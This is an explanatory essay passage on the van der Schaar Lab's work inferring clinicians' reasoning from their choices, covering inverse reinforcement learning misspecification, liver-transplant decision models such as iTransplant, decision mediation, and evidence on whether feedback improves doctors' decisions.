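This would matter for software meant to warn doctors of their biases. An optimistic doctor needs to hear that the test is less accurate than they think. The unbiased doctor already knows its accuracy, and it would be more useful to discuss how much harm an error does. Jarrett and colleagues say that investigators should check whether the projected behavior still resembles the real behavior. That check would not catch the mistake here, because under the wrong explanation the doctor would also stop after two.

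Flexibility is open to a similar confusion. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of economics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. Economists there arrive at essentially the same formula for choice probabilities as the one above, but in their models people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the researcher can't see everything they see. Inverse bounded rational control could therefore count a good decision as a sign of inflexibility if the doctor's reason for it wasn't recorded, like the aunt's cancer in the earlier biopsy example.

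In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate began a mathematical study of how far people can depart from the standard models before IRL infers the wrong rewards. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that very small departures can be enough. For example, if the analyst gets the person's discount rate even slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward can be at least half of the largest possible.

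The reason is that some rewards have no effect on behavior. Imagine adding

*γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where *γ* is the discount factor. This pays a bonus Φ for entering each state and takes it back on leaving, so over time it doesn't change which actions are best. If the person's discount factor is *γ*₁ and the analyst assumes *γ*₂, the bonuses no longer cancel, and (*γ*₁ − *γ*₂)Φ(*s′*) is left over. With factors of 0.95 and 0.94 and a bonus of 1,000, the leftover is 10 points, as much as a correct diagnosis earned in the simulation. Since the bonus never affected the person's behavior, nothing in the data limits its size.

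The same thing can happen if the analyst is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. However, the analyst can misjudge how random a Boltzmann-rational person's choices are and still rank every policy correctly.

These are worst-case results, and a bonus of 1,000 points for entering some state is not a plausible medical preference. Ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid much of the problem, but the analyst would have to be sure not to rule out the true one. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behavior could cause large errors, but that better models reduced them. The theorems cover errors in inferred rewards, not errors in an inferred bias when the investigator has fixed the wrong reward. Still, they show that it is risky to assume a nearly correct model will give nearly correct answers.

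### Evidence beyond recorded choices

More records of the same kind may not help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who choose the better of two options, the kind of judgment developers use to train language models. Its model has the log-odds of choosing option *i* over *j* depend on the difference in value, multiplied by how much attention the person pays, plus a default leaning towards one of them:

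log-odds = *βᵢⱼ*(*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*) + *ηᵢⱼ*.

Whatever values and levels of attention an analyst proposes, some set of defaults will make them fit the observed choices exactly.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for someone who learns by trial and error which option works best. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the person mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes and so sees a 55% success rate. They will choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the true rate were 55%, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two people apart. The lab is in a better position because clinical records include test results as well as actions.

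Intervening can help an observer detect some biases. Biechy and colleagues model confirmation bias as a tendency to discount an option's failures more heavily the more one trusts it. Their observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually gives up on it, while a sufficiently confident person with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect this bias without intervening.

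Researchers could give doctors simulated cases and control the test results, since falsifying real patients' results would be wrong. They could also ask doctors how accurate they think a test is and how bad a wrong diagnosis would be. Doctors may not describe their own reasoning reliably, but their answers would be evidence that doesn't depend on the fitted model. An optimistic doctor should overestimate the test's accuracy, whereas one who is merely less worried about errors should get it about right.

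## From describing decisions to supporting them, 2021 to 2026

Later in 2021, the lab turned from dementia scans to liver transplants, where the records more clearly contain clinicians' own decisions. In the United States, the allocation system offers each donor liver to a patient on the waiting list according to agreed criteria, and a clinician, together with the patient, accepts or declines. *Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making* (Qin, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians turn down as many as half of the offers made to the patient at the top of a waiting list. More than 7,500 Americans die each year while waiting for an organ, and most of them had at least one offer declined on their behalf.

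Some of these refusals may reflect good judgment. But many of the refused organs work well in a later patient, and transplant centers that accept more offers have lower death rates among their highest-ranked patients. That comparison doesn't prove that refusals cause deaths, but it gives more reason to worry about variation than Manski found for guidelines.

### How iTransplant works

The group's model, iTransplant, estimates how much weight clinicians give to each feature of an offer, and lets the weights differ from patient to patient. The researchers first listed 20 criteria, such as the donor's age, whether the donor was local and how ill the patient was. The model then calculates

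*P*(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ*ᵢ* *ρᵢ*(*X*) *mᵢ*)),

where *mᵢ* is the offer's score on criterion *i*, and *ρᵢ*(*X*) is the weight of that criterion for a patient with characteristics *X*.

Suppose for one patient a local donor adds 0.8 to the total, and each decade of the donor's age beyond 50 subtracts 0.5. The clinician would accept a local liver from a 50-year-old 69% of the time and from a 70-year-old 45% of the time. If each decade subtracted only 0.1 for another patient, the clinician would accept the 70-year-old's liver 65% of the time.

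A neural network computes the weights from the patient's characteristics, and its training favors similar weights for similar patients. Clinicians can read the weights, but they can't easily see why the network produced them. CPR, the later method that predicted the dementia scans well, involves the same compromise.

Qin and colleagues also assume that clinicians consider only the immediate benefit of an offer. But a clinician may decline a decent liver because a better one is likely to arrive next week. iTransplant doesn't represent that reasoning separately, so the refusal would appear in the model as a stronger dislike of the first liver's flaws.

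The data covered 190,525 offers. To test the model's predictions, the researchers used ten centers that had each accepted more than 1,000 livers.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Log-likelihood (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, same weights for everyone | 0.794 | −0.538 |
| Random forest | 0.852 | −0.271 |
| Locally weighted regression | 0.865 | −0.256 |
| iTransplant | 0.895 | −0.396 |
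| Black-box network | 0.899 | −0.383 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that iTransplant significantly outperforms every other method except the black box. This holds for ranking offers by how likely they are to be accepted, but two simpler methods did better on log-likelihood, which measures whether the probabilities themselves are accurate.

The researchers also tested whether the weights describe what the model does by making small changes to single features of 200 offers. The predicted probability moved in the direction the weights implied 85% of the time. When they used LIME, a popular tool, to explain the black-box network after the fact, the explanations got the direction right only 47% of the time.

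### What clinicians seemed to want

At one center (center A in the paper), clinicians were less likely to accept livers from older or heavier donors, from donors with hepatitis, and from donors whose hearts had stopped. They preferred local livers, which spend less time in cold storage. They were also more willing to accept livers for patients with a high MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses blood tests to estimate the risk of dying within three months. These preferences match known risk factors, so they are more useful as a check on the model than as a new finding.

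The researchers sorted center A's patients into six groups and found that clinicians were much more willing to accept livers from elsewhere in the region for one group than for another. A model with one set of weights for all patients would not have shown this difference. In the first group, 62.1% of patients had liver cancer and a MELD score below 20, compared with 1.4% in the second. Earlier research had found that such patients cope better with a liver that has spent longer in storage, which would make the clinicians' flexibility reasonable.

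Qin and colleagues then compared center A with a center B that had a similar acceptance rate and number of offers. They trained a separate model on each center's records and applied both to patients from center A. The average predicted chance of acceptance differed by only 0.005, but the two predictions for an individual patient typically differed by 0.11. In one case, center A had accepted a liver from a 53-year-old donor for a very ill 38-year-old patient with a MELD score of 39. Center A's model predicted a 72% chance of acceptance, and center B's model predicted 21%. Donor age was one important reason for the difference. At center B, the predicted chance fell steadily as the donor got older, while at center A it barely changed until the donor was over 30.

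A hospital manager who looked only at acceptance rates would have thought the two centers practised alike, so this is a good case for modeling individual decisions. But center B's clinicians never considered this patient, and iTransplant's log-likelihood is mediocre, which are both reasons not to take 72% and 21% too literally. Some of the typical gap of 0.11 must also be noise, and even a real difference wouldn't show which center was right. One way to estimate the noise would be to train two models on separate halves of center A's records and see how often they disagree.

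The researchers want to build these findings into decision support. They say that most existing tools give generic advice or alerts, and that earlier attempts to reduce bias by reminding clinicians of common errors had mixed success. A tool based on iTransplant could show a clinician which features had most influenced the center's past decisions about similar patients. A clinician at center B might learn that they were about to decide mainly on the basis of donor age, and could consider whether they should. Developers could also use the weights to improve the next version of the tool. The researchers report no trial of such a tool, and they acknowledge that clinicians probably based some decisions on things the model didn't include.

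### When practice changes

iTransplant treats a center's policy as fixed. The lab developed two other models for policies that change, and applied both to American liver transplants.

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, study which patient on the waiting list receives each liver. A "contextual bandit" is a problem in which someone makes a series of choices with different information each time, and learns which choices work from the results. The inverse problem is to watch the choices and infer what the person believed at each point. The model assumes that

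*P*(patient *a* receives the liver) ∝ exp(*α* *ρₜ*·*xₐ*),

where *xₐ* describes the match between patient and liver, *ρₜ* holds the weights at time *t*, and *α* determines how consistently the highest-scoring patient is chosen. For example, take two patients who differ only in INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. If one patient's INR is 3 points higher, *α* is 1 and the weight on INR is 0.2, that patient gets the liver 65% of the time. If the weight rises to 0.5, the figure becomes 82%. By following many such choices, the method can estimate how the weights moved.

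One version assumes that decision-makers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they see results. The other assumes only that the weights usually change gradually. For all seven kinds of simulated decision-maker tested, the second version estimated beliefs more accurately on average than ordinary Bayesian IRL, although some of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

The researchers used the gradual version on real records from 1995 to 2020. In 2000, INR and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, were the least important of eight features. Both are major components of MELD, which the transplant system introduced in 2002, and both became much more important over the following years. They lost importance towards the end of the decade, when more patients were getting extra priority for conditions that MELD doesn't capture, such as liver cancer. They regained importance from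 2015, when the system capped that extra priority. The model had no information about any of these events.

This is decent evidence that the method can detect a change in practice. It is weaker evidence about anyone's beliefs, because the allocation system itself ranks patients partly by MELD. When the rule changes, different patients get livers even if no clinician has changed their mind. The gradual version doesn't contain a theory of learning either, so it can't show that clinicians learned from results. Hüyük and colleagues also suggest that policymakers could use the method to check whether a new guideline had the intended effect, and these objections matter less for that use. For instance, a policymaker might want to investigate why the importance of bilirubin, which is also part of MELD, didn't rise until 2008.

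The second model does include learning. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, return to the choice between accepting and declining an offer. A neural network keeps a running summary, or "memory", of a center's past patients, decisions and results. A second network turns this memory into weights, which give the benefit clinicians seem to expect from accepting the current offer. The greater the expected benefit, the more likely they are to accept. Clinicians in this model needn't follow Bayes' rule, so they can, for example, overreact to a recent death.

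Chan and colleagues found that MELD was the main consideration when it appeared in 2002 but lost weight as the policy stabilized. They also found that after a center declined an offer and the patient did badly, it seemed less inclined to decline the next one, and this shift was larger than the one after a good result. However, the model adds each patient's survival to the memory before the next offer, although the center might not learn of a death for months. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision.

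Allowing the policy to change improved predictions a little. The model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.824, compared with 0.803 for a deep network with a fixed policy. A version of IRL that assumed clinicians knew the true effect of accepting each liver scored 0.553. That fits the lab's complaint that IRL assumes people know more than they do, although the score may also have been low because the method estimated the true effects poorly.

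Hüyük and colleagues explain MELD's decline by pointing to the growing number of exceptions, while Chan and colleagues think clinicians became reluctant to rely on a single score. Both could be right, since one paper studies who received each liver and the other studies which offers a center accepted. But neither tests its explanation, and it's easy to find a plausible event that matches a curve after seeing the curve. Chan and colleagues warn that their method gives only one plausible account of behavior, and that someone could misuse it to attribute the wrong intentions to a clinician.

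### Deciding when to step in

*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) examines whether a machine should interfere with a person's decision, which describing the decision doesn't settle. In the paper, an assistant sees a fallible clinician's choice and can accept it, substitute another or ask an expert. Asking the expert avoids a mistake but uses resources such as a specialist's time. It also gives the assistant a new example to learn from, so the assistant should ask more readily when the answer would help with many later cases, even if it is fairly confident about the present one.

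This is closer to practical help than any of the transplant models. But the assistant mainly needs to predict what the expert would do, which it can do without a model of why the clinician got it wrong.

In its partnership roadmap, the van der Schaar Lab tries to combine the two kinds of work. The first is explaining models to people. A doctor might see which features mattered to a prediction, which past patients were similar, or an equation that approximates the model. The equation can be a practical necessity, because the American Joint Committee on Cancer requires prognostic models to take that form. The second is giving machines an account of how people make decisions, with methods like inverse decision modeling. Doing both is meant to "close the loop" between clinician and machine. This loop differs slightly from the short feedback cycle of 2021, in which the doctor would see a model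 of their own behavior and could correct it, because under the roadmap a machine could learn a great deal about a doctor without the doctor seeing any of it.

### What became of the name

Van der Schaar was still using the name in January 2023, when she was due to speak at the Alan Turing Institute. The van der Schaar Lab's *Bridging Machine Learning and Behaviour Models Talk* page lists her talk as "Quantitative Epistemology: A machine learning field aimed at creating a new human-machine partnership".

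The lab then turned to broader agendas. In *The case for Reality-centric AI*, van der Schaar and Andrew Rashbass, a former chief executive of The Economist Group, argue that researchers put too much effort into tidy problems like games and too little into places where data are poor and goals conflict. Their eight-part agenda includes keeping models under human control and in line with human goals, and working out when and how models should communicate with people. None of the eight parts is about studying how people decide.

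By 2025 the van der Schaar Lab was concentrating on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps. The lab's *AI Agents*, published that September, describes seven kinds, including "copilots" such as CliMB, which guides clinicians through building a predictive model without writing code. The article also promotes "Genies", a proposed generation of more creative and adaptable agents whose purpose is "not replacement but human empowerment". According to the lab's *Our lab’s annual showcase highlighting our vision and leadership*, Genies was the vision behind its latest research at its October 2025 open house.

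The van der Schaar Lab's *The AI empowered clinician* illustrates the idea with a fictional doctor, Maya Alvarez, and her Genie, Evita. Evita has adapted to Maya's "unique decision-making style", which sounds like the 2021 program. Evita searches the literature, compares cases, consults other Genies and draws up plans for Maya to approve. But Evita never tells Maya that she is giving too much weight to one test, or that she tends to settle on a diagnosis too early. Evita gives Maya more information and more capacity to act on it, on the assumption that Maya's judgment is good.

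In August 2026 the van der Schaar Lab still listed its page on quantitative epistemology, along with a later essay called *The case for Human AI Empowerment*. The lab's *Exploring human and machine intelligence*, an undated series of conversations with Rashbass, includes quantitative epistemology among its "less-known subjects". The lab's description of itself mentions inverse reinforcement learning and machine learning for human empowerment. So the methods and the general aim have continued, but mostly separately. The original plan of modeling a doctor's reasoning to improve it no longer seems central.

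Some of the inverse methods now serve a different purpose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review how developers use IRL to align language models with what people want. Developers train a reward model on demonstrations of good answers and people's preferences between answers, then use it to score the language model's answers during further training. In its early papers, the lab treated the inferred reward as a description of a doctor and worried about whether that description was fair. Here the reward is a tool for improving a machine, and nobody needs to learn anything about the people who supplied the preferences. This is ordinary value learning, which the lab had set aside in its 2021 work.

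### Does feedback improve decisions?

The program was meant to help clinicians make better decisions by showing them a model of their own decisions. None of the lab's three transplant papers tests whether it does. The closest large body of evidence is on audit and feedback, in which clinicians receive a summary of their past performance, often compared with a target or with their colleagues' performance.

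*Audit and feedback* (Ivers and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 studies for Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Showing clinicians their own behavior increased desired practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points compared with no feedback, although the median improvement was only 2.7. Feedback can therefore change clinicians' behavior, but usually not by much.

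In most of those studies, it was clear what clinicians should do, such as prescribe fewer antibiotics. Nobody has an equally clear standard for which livers to accept. It is also uncertain whether explaining why clinicians decline offers would help more than counting how many they decline. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some transplant centers to receive reports based on iTransplant and others to receive only their acceptance rates, then comparing deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant. If the two groups did equally well, the inferred weights would have added nothing useful.

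### If the machine is the better doctor

The program has always aimed to empower clinicians, not replace them. This aim was easier to defend when the machines performed worse. In MAMMO, the radiologists found nearly twice as many cancers as the classifier did. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that month, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

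With a gap that large, correcting a doctor's reasoning seems like an indirect way to get the right diagnosis, because a doctor who overcame every bias the lab has modeled might still do much worse than the machine.

The best defense of the program is that better machines make it more important to understand doctors, as long as doctors have the final say. Suppose physicians saw the system's answers to the very hard cases but substituted their own half the time, without knowing which answer was more likely to be right. They would get about 60% right, and most of the improvement over 36% could depend on how they used the advice. It would help to know when a physician overrules good advice, and whether the cause is a misreading of the evidence, distrust of the machine or something the patient said. The lab's inverse methods are meant to distinguish between such explanations, but they haven't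 yet been shown to do so with working clinicians.

Many decisions also have no predetermined right answer. The 38-year-old at center A could take the older donor's liver or wait for another. A machine might predict survival under either choice better than any clinician, but the right decision would still depend on how the patient felt about the risks.

This reply is much weaker where a machine decides alone, as MAMMO did for many of its patients.
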